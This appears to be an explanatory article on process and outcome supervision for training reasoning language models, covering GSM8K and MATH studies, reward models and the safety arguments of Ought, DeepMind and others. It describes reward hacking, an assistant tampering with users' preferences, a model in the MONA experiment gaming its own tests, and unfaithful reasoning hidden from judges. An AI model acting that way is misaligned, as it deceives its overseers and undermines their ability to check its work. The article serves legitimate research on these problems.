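# Process supervision and its part in training reasoning models

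## What do process supervision and outcome supervision mean?

In process supervision, a person or program judges each step of an AI system's written reasoning, and the system learns from those judgements. In outcome supervision, the person or program judges only the final result, for example by checking the answer against an answer key. Researchers have compared the two mainly in mathematics, using large language models, which are systems like GPT-4 that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

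A small algebra problem shows the difference. Suppose x is positive and 3x² + 5 = 17. What is x? A model writes:

1. Subtract 5 from both sides, so 3x² = 12.
2. Divide both sides by 3, so x² = 4.
3. To undo the square, divide the right-hand side by 2, so x = 4 ÷ 2 = 2.
4. Since 2 is positive, the answer is x = 2.

The answer is right, but step 3 is wrong because it halves 4 instead of taking its square root. Both operations give 2, but if step 2 had ended in x² = 9, halving would have given 4.5 instead of 3. In the talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) used a similar toy problem, x² = 4, to explain the idea.

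Outcome supervision gives the whole solution one mark, "correct", even though step 3 is wrong. Process supervision marks steps 1 and 2 correct and step 3 incorrect. Studies treat step 4 differently. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at the AI laboratory DeepMind counted every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stopped labelling at the first mistake.

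A trace error is a wrong step in a solution whose final answer is right. In one problem from the DeepMind study, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day", and doubled six to get the right answer, 12.

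### Generators and reward models

A model's chain of thought is the text in which it works through a problem before giving its answer. A step is one unit of that text, usually a line. The generator is the model that writes the solutions. Its output is partly random, so asking it to solve the same problem a hundred times produces a hundred somewhat different solutions, some right and some wrong. Someone then has to decide which one to keep.

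Majority voting, the method that needs the least compute, samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. It works surprisingly well and doesn't need a second model. However, a program must be able to match the answers against one another, which rules out proofs and essays, and the method fails whenever the generator's most common answer is wrong.

The alternative to majority voting is to train a reward model, called a "verifier" in older papers, which scores another model's output. Best-of-N sampling generates N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. If 60 samples out of 100 share the same error, majority voting returns the error, while a good reward model can still pick a correct solution from the other 40. A bad reward model can do worse than voting by picking the one wrong solution that looks persuasive. Some researchers combine the methods. Uesato and colleagues,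 for example, weight each sample's vote by its score.

Reward models differ in what they estimate. An outcome reward model, or ORM, estimates

P(final answer correct | problem, solution).

A process reward model, or PRM, estimates

P(step t correct | problem, steps up to t).

In both cases the reward model is usually itself a language model, adapted to put out a probability. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score of step t as

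r_t = σ(f_θ(x, s_{1:t})),

where x is the problem, s_{1:t} is the solution up to and including step t, f_θ is the raw number that the network puts out, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training compares r_t with a label. In a common version the penalty is −log r_t if the step is correct and −log(1 − r_t) if it is not, so a score of 0.99 on a wrong step costs about 460 times as much as a score of 0.01. An ORM can train on exactly the same penalty. Only the labels change.

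Since a PRM gives several scores per solution, best-of-N needs a rule for combining them. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives an estimate of the probability that every step is right. If the four steps of the algebra solution scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.90, the product would be about 0.09, and the solution would rank below almost any solution without errors. Multiplying slightly penalizes long solutions. Ten steps scored at 0.97 each give a product of 0.74, and twenty give 0.54, even though the steps in the longer solution are no worse. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this bias.

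An ORM can also produce a running score, which causes much confusion. Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM to make a prediction after every step, just like their PRM. But the ORM's label for each step was whether the whole solution reached the right answer, so its running score estimates the chance that the solution will end in the right answer, whereas the PRM's score estimates whether the work so far is sound. After step 3 of the algebra problem, an ideal ORM would give a score near 1, because the solution has already reached x = 2, while an ideal PRM would give a score near 0. In mathematics the two scores mostly agree, because a wrong step usually ruins the answer, but this isn't guaranteed in other fields.

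### Credit assignment

The main technical argument for process supervision concerns credit assignment, which means working out which steps caused a good or bad result. If a ten-step solution ends in a wrong answer, the outcome label shows only that at least one step went wrong. A reward model trained on such labels has to learn where errors occur from what the failures have in common across a large number of solutions. A process label gives the location directly, for example by marking the first six steps as correct and the seventh as incorrect.

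Lightman and colleagues point out that outcome labels become less informative as the questions get harder. When nearly all of a generator's attempts contain an error, another "incorrect" label gives the reward model almost no new information. A process label on the same failed attempt is still useful because it shows where the first error occurred.

When a solution reaches the right answer, the two kinds of label agree only if every step is correct. Outcome supervision still labels a solution with a trace error as correct, so an ORM that trains on the algebra solution above learns, to a small extent, that halving is a good way to undo a square.

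Process supervision is more expensive than outcome supervision. A program can check millions of final answers against an answer key at almost no cost, but judging steps originally required people who could follow the mathematics. OpenAI's PRM800K dataset, with its 800,000 human step labels, was expensive to make, and Lightman described recruiting university students in mathematics and physics for the labelling. A fair comparison therefore has to account for both how much a model learns from each kind of label and how many labels the same money buys.

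### The first verifiers for word problems

Sampling many solutions and letting a trained model choose among them is somewhat older than the debate over whether to supervise individual steps. For math problems written in plain language, later studies built on *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, in which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained what would now count as an ORM.

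Cobbe and colleagues began by making GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. People wrote the problems, and wrote the solutions in ordinary sentences. Each problem takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them, but the models of 2021 could not. A single early mistake usually spoiled the rest of the solution, and the models had no way of going back. Writing out the steps still helped. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored 5.2% when trained to give the answer directly and 20.6% when trained to write a full solution first.

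Training the verifier took three stages:

1. Train a generator on the human-written solutions, for only two passes through the data. With more passes its samples became too alike to be useful.
2. Sample 100 solutions from the generator for each training problem, and label each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone.
3. Train the verifier on those labelled solutions, for a single pass, to predict the label.

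At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that was trained on the same human solutions and gave a single answer. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that using a verifier improved performance roughly as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size.

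That figure describes a saving in model size, but the small model uses more computation on every question. By a rough count, generating a hundred solutions with a 6-billion-parameter model takes more than three times as much computation as generating one with a 175-billion-parameter model, and scoring them takes more still. The method also gave no benefit when the training set was small. Still, in 2021 a 175-billion-parameter model was expensive to train and hard to run, so it was useful to learn that checking solutions could substitute for a larger model.

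Cobbe and colleagues also found that a verifier making a prediction after every token ended up better than one making a single prediction at the end. They guessed that the running prediction pushed the verifier to judge the reasoning throughout instead of memorising answers, which hints at the later argument for judging steps. But a small verifier worked well with a large generator, which suggested to them that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues. With the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose until there were about 400 solutions to choose from, then began to fall. They explained that a large enough set of solutions will include some wrong ones that the verifier scores highly. They also acknowledged that some of the solutions labelled "correct" reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

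Later studies used a harder test called MATH. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It contains 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, each with a worked solution and a final answer that a program can check. The language models they tested solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 of a sample of 20.

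### Three uses of a reward model

Cobbe and colleagues used their verifier to choose among finished samples. A reward model can also guide a search or supply the reward for training the generator. People often speak of "using process supervision" without saying which of these uses they mean, and the difference matters a great deal when interpreting the evidence.

Choosing among finished samples is the easiest use of a reward model. The reward model scores complete solutions, the generator doesn't change, and a scoring mistake affects the answer to only one question.

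In a guided search, the reward model scores steps while the solution is still being generated. The generator proposes several candidates for the next step, the reward model scores them, and the system drops the weak branches and continues from the strong ones. PRMs are designed to score partial solutions, but guided search needs those scores to be reliable before the consequences of a step are visible, because the system can't return to a good branch it has dropped. A reward model that ranks complete solutions well can therefore be less effective at guiding a search. In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues found that reranking after each step was slightly worse than reranking whole solutions, with 1–2% more wrong final answers.

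Supplying reward in training means reinforcement learning. The generator, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, writes solutions, each solution receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that highly rewarded solutions become more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the core of the update as

Δθ ∝ Ψ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t).

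Here π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, writes a_t after the text s_t. The gradient ∇_θ gives the direction of change in θ that makes a_t more probable, and Ψ_t measures how good the result was. If Ψ_t is positive, the policy becomes more likely to write a_t after s_t, and if it is negative, less likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes this as the gradient from ordinary training on example texts, except that each response is weighted by its reward.

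In the algebra example, a plain outcome reward gives all four steps the same positive Ψ_t, so halving becomes a little more probable, like the other steps. A process reward can give step 3 its own negative value.

Errors in the reward model also do the most damage during training. Suppose one solution in ten thousand contains some odd phrasing that the reward model badly overrates. Best-of-100 will include such a solution for about one question in a hundred. In reinforcement learning, each time such a solution appears, it earns a high reward and becomes more common, and over thousands of updates it can come to dominate the policy's output. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what it was meant to measure. The policy also changes during training, so the reward model has to score solutions from a different policy than the one whose solutions it learned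 from.

Evidence for one use is therefore not evidence for another. Uesato and colleagues reported separate results for models without a reward model, models that used one only for reranking, and models that also used one in reinforcement learning. Lightman and colleagues kept the generator fixed, did no reinforcement learning on it, and measured their reward models only by best-of-N. Their result is the best-known evidence for process supervision, but it concerns choosing among finished samples. It cannot by itself show whether step-by-step rewards would help to train a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1, which learned by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering.

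## Why did safety researchers want to reward reasoning steps?

The researchers who argued for process supervision on safety grounds in 2022 were more concerned with tasks where nobody can check the answer, or where an AI system could interfere with the check, than with mathematics. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) made this case in the essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They worked at Ought, a small AI lab that was building Elicit, an assistant that helps researchers find and review scientific papers.

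### Ought's two arguments

Stuhlmüller and Byun applied the idea to whole AI systems as well as to written reasoning. In an outcome-based system, training adjusts every part to improve one overall measure of success. In a process-based system, the designers (or the system itself) divide the task into smaller tasks that make sense on their own, and each part learns its task from human demonstrations or feedback. People already trust some things because they understand how they work. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, even though they had not seen similar telescopes succeed.

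Their main example is a person deciding whether to take iron supplements, who might review the literature like this:

1. Clarify the question, including the kind of iron, the hoped-for benefits and what would settle the decision.
2. Search for studies.
3. Check whether each study looked at similar people, whether it was a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
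4. Discard the studies that fail any check.
5. Summarise what remains, or relax the question and search again if nothing does.

To train an AI system on the outcomes of its health advice, someone would have to find out whether the people who took the advice became healthier, which could take years. Checking whether a study was randomised usually takes minutes. In its August 2022 *AMA*, an online question session, Ought showed how to divide such checks further. It split "Was this a double-blind study?" into separate questions about the participants and the researchers, and eventually into a question as small as whether one paragraph mentions a placebo.

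Stuhlmüller and Byun's first argument is that training on outcomes gives AI some abilities sooner than others, because it works best when results arrive quickly. Results come quickly when the task is to keep people watching videos or to persuade them in short conversations. For long-range forecasting, government policy and research on AI safety itself, they arrive late or never. AI can learn these slower tasks without waiting for the results, but only if people can divide them into short ones that they know how to judge. A commenter on *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* doubted that anyone had the right processes to teach, and worried that fixed ones would limit a model's creativity. Stuhlmüller and Byun called their own iron-supplement procedure far from great.

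The second argument is about safety. Nobody knows how to specify an objective such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so developers train on substitutes, such as user ratings or profits. These substitutes can't fully distinguish good results from results that only seem good. As AI systems become more capable, they will find more ways to score higher on these substitutes, and some of the easiest may involve compromising sensors or corrupting institutions. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that a system built from parts with understood roles avoids this problem because it has no outcome measure to game. Their claim is a little too strong, since a human judge's approval is also a measure, and a system can learn to produce steps that look better than they are.

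### The tampering argument

Uesato and colleagues gave a more precise version of the safety argument in the discussion section of their DeepMind study. They considered an assistant that repeatedly interacts with the same users and learns from their total satisfaction. It could do well by shifting the users' preferences towards things that are easier to provide. This is tampering, which means corrupting the source of the feedback to get better feedback.

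An assistant trained on total user satisfaction can have an incentive to change the user's tastes. Suppose it recommends a film every evening. A good recommendation tonight scores 8 out of 10, and so do the next ten. A recommendation that nudges the user towards formulaic films scores only 7 tonight, but the next ten score 9 each because the user has become easier to please. The totals are 88 and 97, so training favours the nudge. If each rating instead rewards only the recommendation it was given for, training favours the good recommendation, because the later 9s no longer count towards the nudge.

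Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that this doesn't stop an assistant from changing people's preferences. It only stops training from favouring an action for its later effects on the judge. If the nudge itself earned a 9 tonight, either scheme would reward it.

The alternative is to keep outcome-based training, watch for tampering and penalise it. Uesato and colleagues objected that developers can penalise only the tampering they detect, and it's hard to tell whether a system has influenced someone's preferences. Penalties may therefore remove only the obvious cases.

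### Competition and the alignment tax

Good arguments for rewarding reasoning steps might not be enough, because developers also want performance. Stuhlmüller and Byun called outcome-based optimisation an "attractor", a state that systems tend to drift towards. A team may start with a system whose parts each have a clear job, but if it tracks one overall measure, training all the parts together will usually improve it. Each part then does whatever improves that measure, and soon nobody can interpret the part on its own.

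A small change can start the drift toward training on outcomes. A process-based question-answering system might use separate networks to write search queries, extract passages and summarise them, each trained on human examples. WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that searched the web, kept much of this structure, but Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote that it learned to make whichever queries led to highly rated answers. They also noted that networks trained as a whole had outperformed the structured systems first used in image recognition and language processing.

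They hoped an advanced process-based system could protect itself by reviewing proposed changes and rejecting any that made a part's role less clear. One commenter on the essay asked why the system's operators would keep such a rule under strong pressure to optimise for results. Another replied that the operators would worry about how an opaque system behaves in unfamiliar conditions. That is a real reason for caution, but a company could also respond by testing more.

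An alignment tax is the performance lost by making a system safer, and companies that accept this loss risk falling behind those that don't. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reward model trained on step labels picked correct solutions more often than one trained on final answers. They therefore described the alignment tax of process supervision as negative, and hoped this would encourage others to adopt it.

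Safety researchers gave two reasons for calling process supervision safer. It rewards good reasoning directly, instead of treating a good outcome as a sign of good reasoning. It also encourages models to follow reasoning that people endorse, which should make the reasoning more legible, meaning easier for a person to follow and check. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, illustrated legibility with an AI system that has to design a much cheaper solar panel. The system could provide obscure software and factory instructions, with the assurance that its instructions have worked before, or it could explain the engineering so well that a human team could work out the rest.

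However, the OpenAI experiments measured performance, not safety. The generator stayed fixed, so no model in the study learned to write more legible or honest solutions. A reader raised a similar objection under a copy of the announcement by Lightman and others on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The announcement limited its claim about the alignment tax to mathematics.

Mathematics is also where the safety argument matters least, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other fields, as Uesato and colleagues pointed out, bad behaviour can improve the result, for example when manipulating users makes them report more satisfaction. A negative alignment tax in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about the tasks that worried Ought.

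### Two meanings of process supervision

By 2023 people were using "process supervision" both for judging whether each step is correct, as OpenAI's labellers did, and for withholding all feedback that depends on outcomes. Karnofsky used the second sense when he described "process-based" systems as ones that learn from human approval of their plans and "rarely or never" from the results. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that it had taken him many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to understand what Karnofsky meant.

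A system can have the first without the second. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a coding experiment at Google DeepMind. A language model received a programming problem in plain English and worked in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output, and a second language model scored them for validity and correctness. It then wrote a program meant to pass those tests and was scored on how many the program passed.

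Each step had its own reward, so this counts as process supervision in the first sense. But ordinary reinforcement learning also passes later rewards back to earlier steps. With r₁ as the reward for the tests and r₂ as the reward for the program, it trained the model to write tests that maximise

r₁ + r₂.

The model learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass. For example, if the right output is "True" in all ten tests, a program that always prints "True" passes every one. The first judge accepted such tests because it checked whether they were correct but not whether they covered the problem. Rewards rose during training, but the programs did badly on a separate set of good tests not shown to the model.

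Farquhar and colleagues then trained the model with the same judges and scores, but let each step learn only from its own reward. The choice of tests now depended only on r₁, so the model no longer benefited from choosing easy ones. It earned less reward overall but wrote better programs. The researchers call the method MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimization is short-sighted because it ignores later rewards, but the judge may look ahead and approve a step because it seems useful for later ones.

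The experiment was artificial. It had only two steps, and the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, so the model could still write a program that just listed the expected outputs. But the experiment shows that marking every step doesn't remove the incentive to tamper with later marks.

A step label is also partly an outcome label if the judge decides whether the step was good by looking at what happened afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the judge to predict whether a step will help, without seeing the result. This requirement rules out several of the automatic labelling methods that later replaced human labellers.

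The arguments from 2022 and 2023 rely on different meanings of "process supervision". Judging individual steps is enough to train a reward model on where a mistake occurred, and it may encourage legible reasoning. The tampering argument holds only if outcomes don't affect the reward for earlier steps, so it doesn't apply to a system that combines step scores with ordinary reinforcement learning on the final answer.

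### The limits of human judgement

People can reward only the steps they recognise as good. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layouts. An outcome-based system can try a layout and measure the chip's area and power consumption, whereas a process-based one needs detailed expert knowledge of chip design. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A human judge scoring it at the time would probably have marked it down.

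Byrnes expected this tax to become enormous once AI systems could run long projects. Suppose an AI system is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but a judge who hasn't followed the project can't tell it from thousands of similar, useless ones. The system isn't rewarded for the aeroplane's success, so only the judge's opinion steers it. Byrnes doubted that such a system could get anything significant done, but conceded that the tax might be zero or negative for the AI of 2023.

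One reply is to help the judge, and Uesato and colleagues suggested doing so through amplification, which divides a hard question into easier ones, and debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers. Farquhar and colleagues added that MONA could still produce superhuman performance, and more readily than training a model to copy people. But they accepted that a system trained with MONA would probably never find Move 37.

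They thought the loss could be worth it when the reward is unreliable. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the reward has flaws, a strange strategy with a high score may be a real discovery or may exploit those flaws, and people may have no way to tell which. The objection is therefore strong for chip layouts and competition mathematics, where measurements are reliable, and much weaker for policy advice, where there may be no good outcome measure. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes could do only limited harm.

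### Reasoning that the judge can't see

A model's written steps may leave out or misdescribe what led to its answer. Faithfulness is how well the steps reflect what led to the answer. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that most of a model's reasoning happens inside the network and that the text need not represent it, especially where deception is possible.

Byrnes described an AI system that has to find a cheaper design for lidar, the laser sensors used in some self-driving cars. The system alternates between thinking and printing a step. Byrnes called the name "process-based" "almost a shell game" because the printed steps look like a process, but each one is also the outcome of thinking that nobody has judged.

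Ought responded by keeping the hidden thinking small. A small model that only decides whether a paragraph mentions a placebo has little room for a hidden plan. Byrnes agreed that tight limits on hidden thinking would reduce the danger, but doubted that such a system could do much useful work. A commenter on *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* questioned whether a system made of many understandable parts is itself understandable. The commenter argued that a program with thousands of lines of human-written code can fail in less predictable ways than a network trained for one known outcome.

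Karnofsky's version doesn't require the reasoning steps to be faithful. As Byrnes explains it, an AI system could think unobserved for five hours and then propose sending an email, as long as it has no contact with the outside world during those hours and training depends only on how good the proposal looks before anyone carries it out. Byrnes accepted that this solves one problem, in which an AI system stumbles on slightly manipulative behaviour, gets better results, and becomes bolder as training rewards those results.

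Byrnes still worried that a system learning to predict what judges approve of could acquire its own long-term goals and act on them later. Karnofsky replied that this was noticeably less likely if training never rewarded the pursuit of unintended outcomes. Neither had experiments to settle the point. But unfaithful reasoning clearly weakens the hope for legibility more than it weakens the tampering argument, which only concerns what the training rewards.

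### Faster progress in AI

If process supervision makes AI better at reasoning, it may also bring dangerous AI closer. A participant in Ought's question session asked why its work wouldn't "kill us all", since AI that can plan its way through vague, complicated problems is what many people fear. Ought replied that the danger comes from planning ability that people can't direct, and that a system made of understood parts would be easier to direct. It hoped others would copy the approach out of self-interest. The participant answered that good reasoning is about as general as an ability can be, and that someone could use it to plan military robots.

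*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 LessWrong post, makes a broader version of Ought's reply, with process supervision as one example. It argues that companies will build more capable AI anyway, so it would be better if the methods that make AI capable also made it safe. A commenter objected that a method can improve AI without making safe AI easier to build relative to dangerous AI. If it brings both forward by a year, for instance, the dangerous kind still arrives first. The writers agreed and said they meant methods that inherently improve safety and performance together, so that the most competitive choice is also a safer one.

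Process supervision doesn't clearly meet that standard. Lightman and colleagues measured an improvement from judging steps, but the protection against tampering comes from withholding outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues found that withholding outcomes led to better programs when the reward was easy to exploit, but they expected it to lower the measured reward almost by definition. A company that trusts its outcome measure can therefore use step scores to improve performance while still training on outcomes.

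## What did DeepMind's 2022 comparison find?

In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome supervision by training a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K's grade-school word problems with several mixtures of the two kinds of feedback. They measured how often each version got the answer wrong and how often it got the answer right through faulty reasoning.

A program can measure final-answer error, because every answer in GSM8K is a whole number. Measuring trace error requires human raters. Uesato and colleagues defined it as the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step, and they reported it separately because checking only the final answer misses those steps. A pupil using a tutoring program that made such errors would learn them. For each of ten versions of the model, raters checked 200 right-answer solutions, with two people judging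 each one.

### Three ways to choose what the model imitates

The simplest process-based version learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K, which counts as process supervision because those solutions include every step. The most outcome-based version had only five worked solutions, as examples in its prompt, and otherwise learned from its own attempts through expert iteration.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex. A slow "expert" program searched thousands of continuations to find a good move, and a fast neural network, the "apprentice", learned to imitate its choices. The improved apprentice guided the next search, which made the expert stronger, and the cycle repeated.

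For a language model, the search can consist of writing many solutions and keeping the good ones. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) selected solutions by their final answer alone. They had a model attempt a set of problems, trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeated the process with the improved model. If an attempt failed, they gave the model the answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. On GSM8K, a 6-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 10.7% accuracy, compared with 5.8% when trained to give answers directly. Filtering by answer is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

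Uesato and colleagues compared three rules for choosing what the model should imitate in the next round:

1. Under the final-answer rule, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned from solutions that reached the right answer.
2. Under the ORM rule, it wrote 96 solutions and learned from the one that the outcome reward model scored highest.
3. Under the PRM rule, it wrote 96 candidates for the next step and continued from the one that the process reward model scored highest, until it gave an answer or had written 15 steps.

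The final-answer rule can accept nonsensical reasoning, as it does in the face-mask problem. The model justified doubling 6 masks by saying that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day". Doubling happens to be right, so a program that looks only for "12" accepts the solution, and the next round of training makes such writing more likely. A good PRM would reject the nonsensical step. Uesato and colleagues chose this as an especially bad example from the version trained on answers alone.

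The ORM had far more training data than the PRM. Outcome labels took almost no effort to produce, so the ORM could learn from 96 solutions per training problem, or roughly 680,000 in all. For the PRM, people marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualifying test for this task, and the researchers later discarded the work of four of them. Because the label set was so small, they started the PRM from the finished ORM and made only small adjustments.

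### The results

The table gives error rates in percent. Each range runs from the rate at which both raters found an error to the rate at which at least one did.

| What the model learned from | How the system chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
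| Right answers only | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
| Human-written solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |
| Human-written solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

With majority voting, the model trained with outcome supervision, using only correct final answers, solved nearly as many problems as the model trained to imitate human-written solutions. It also needed far less human input, between one and four tokens per problem instead of hundreds. But its reasoning was flawed more often. Its trace error, the share of solutions with faulty reasoning, was 19.8%, compared with 11.4% for the model that imitated people.

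The best system first imitated human solutions, then learned from the scores of an outcome-trained reward model (ORM). It ended with 12.7% final-answer error and 3.4% trace error, compared with 16.8% and 14.0% for the best earlier results on GSM8K, which came from larger models. The equivalent system with a PRM did slightly worse, at 12.9% and 3.8%. That difference is about three problems out of 1,319 and less than one flawed solution in 200, so it doesn't show that the ORM was better. But human step labels brought no visible benefit over outcome labels here.

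The two reward models weren't compared on equal terms. The PRM had few labels of its own and chose one step at a time, while the ORM chose among complete solutions. In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues noticed that choosing step by step often failed because all the candidates for a step made the same mistake. Complete solutions varied more. Lightman and others at OpenAI, who collected far more step labels, later found the process-supervised reward model "much more reliable".

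The most surprising comparison is between two systems that learned from final answers and never trained on human-written solutions. One trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and used an ORM only to choose among finished samples. Its trace error was 12.4%. The other also used the ORM in training, learning from the solutions it scored highest. This system had a trace error of 5.5% and got more answers right.

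### What the outcome reward model learned

It's odd that training with the ORM worked better than training with an answer key, since the key checks each final answer directly and the ORM only estimates whether it is right. To investigate, Uesato and colleagues compared the ORM's predictions at each step with human step labels and with outcome labels, using 913 steps from 162 solutions. The predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels, the kind the ORM was trained on, only 77% of the time.

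The DeepMind researchers' explanation is that recognising a sound step is easier than solving the problem. To check an answer directly, the ORM would have to work out the right answer internally. It could instead learn to recognise faulty steps, since they usually lead to wrong answers in these problems. Choosing solutions by ORM score would then favour sound reasoning, even though nobody had labelled the steps.

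Part of the gap could arise simply because early steps may not reveal a later mistake. If a solution goes wrong at step 5, the outcome label for steps 1 to 4 is "incorrect", but a good predictor that sees no sign of the coming mistake will score those steps as correct, which matches the step labels. However, Uesato and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared only the last step of each solution, where there is nothing left to predict. On the last step, the two labels differ only if the solution has a trace error. The ORM must therefore have scored most solutions with trace errors as incorrect despite their right answers, although the sample of 162 solutions can't have contained many of them.

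The trace errors are further evidence that the ORM could detect more than right answers. Choosing solutions by ORM score instead of majority vote cut the trace error of the model that imitated people from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error is measured only among solutions with right answers, so a reward model that could detect only right answers wouldn't have reduced it.

Better reasoning also made it easier to tell when the system was likely to be wrong. Uesato and colleagues let the system decline the 30% of questions on which its chosen solution had the lowest reward-model score. Final-answer error fell about fivefold for the model that imitated people, from 14.1% to 2.7% with the PRM, but only about threefold for the model that learned from right answers alone. Uesato and colleagues suggested that step scores are a better guide to confidence when fewer right answers are reached through wrong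 steps, but they didn't test this.

### How reliable are the trace errors?

The trace-error figures are rough. For the two models that used majority voting, the ranges are 7.9–31.7% and 4.8–18.0%, which overlap widely. The raters agreed 87% of the time on whether a whole solution was correct, but they would often have agreed by chance because most of the solutions were correct. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.34.

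Some disagreement among raters is unavoidable, because a mistake that leaves the final answer correct tends to be subtle. But the errors they marked also varied widely in kind. Uesato and colleagues printed five randomly chosen trace errors from the model trained using only correct final answers. In one, the model calculated that a leaking boat had taken on 1.6 litres of water, then gave the correct final answer, 16. In another, a rater had objected to a blank line, though the researchers considered the solution correct.

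The pattern also doesn't hold for every kind of process reward. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with only 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, rewarding each step whose calculation matched the reference solution. It got 63.7% of the answers right, compared with 53.8% for a model rewarded only for answers. But in a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the other model. Rewarding the numbers rather than the arguments led the model to write long and repetitive solutions. The sample is tiny, but the result illustrates that rewarding each step needn't improve the reasoning.

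### Is mathematics special?

Uesato and colleagues warned that their ORM may have learned to check steps only because a wrong step in mathematics rarely leads to the right answer. In domains where bad reasoning often reaches the right answer, outcome labels would be much less useful for telling it apart from good reasoning.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this condition into a theorem. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, β the probability that unsound reasoning does, and p the share of the model's solutions with sound reasoning. Each right answer earns a reward of 1, and training compares each solution's reward with the average for that problem, which is

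pα + (1 − p)β.

A sound solution beats this average by (1 − p)(α − β), and an unsound one falls short of it by p(α − β). Training then divides both differences by the spread of the rewards, which doesn't change their signs. So if α is greater than β, rewarding only answers still makes sound reasoning more common.

Suppose half the solutions are sound, and sound reasoning always succeeds. If unsound reasoning succeeds 5% of the time, as it might in a word problem, a sound solution scores 0.475 above the average. If the question is true-or-false and unsound reasoning succeeds half the time, that advantage falls to 0.25. The theorem also groups all unsound reasoning together, so training could still strengthen a particular bad habit that usually gives the right answer, even while making unsound reasoning rarer overall.

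Zelikman and colleagues had already warned that when a question has two possible answers, a lot of poor reasoning would still reach the right one. Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, confirmed this with true-or-false logic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model is given rules such as "every dog is a mammal" and must decide whether some conclusion about Sam follows. Training a model on its own solutions that reached the right answer produced no meaningful improvement. The researchers then gave the model a tool that allowed only valid deductions, although the model could still stop deducing and guess. Training on all the solutions that reached the right answer now raised accuracy from 72% to 80%, while training only on those that the tool had fully certified raised it to as much as 86%.

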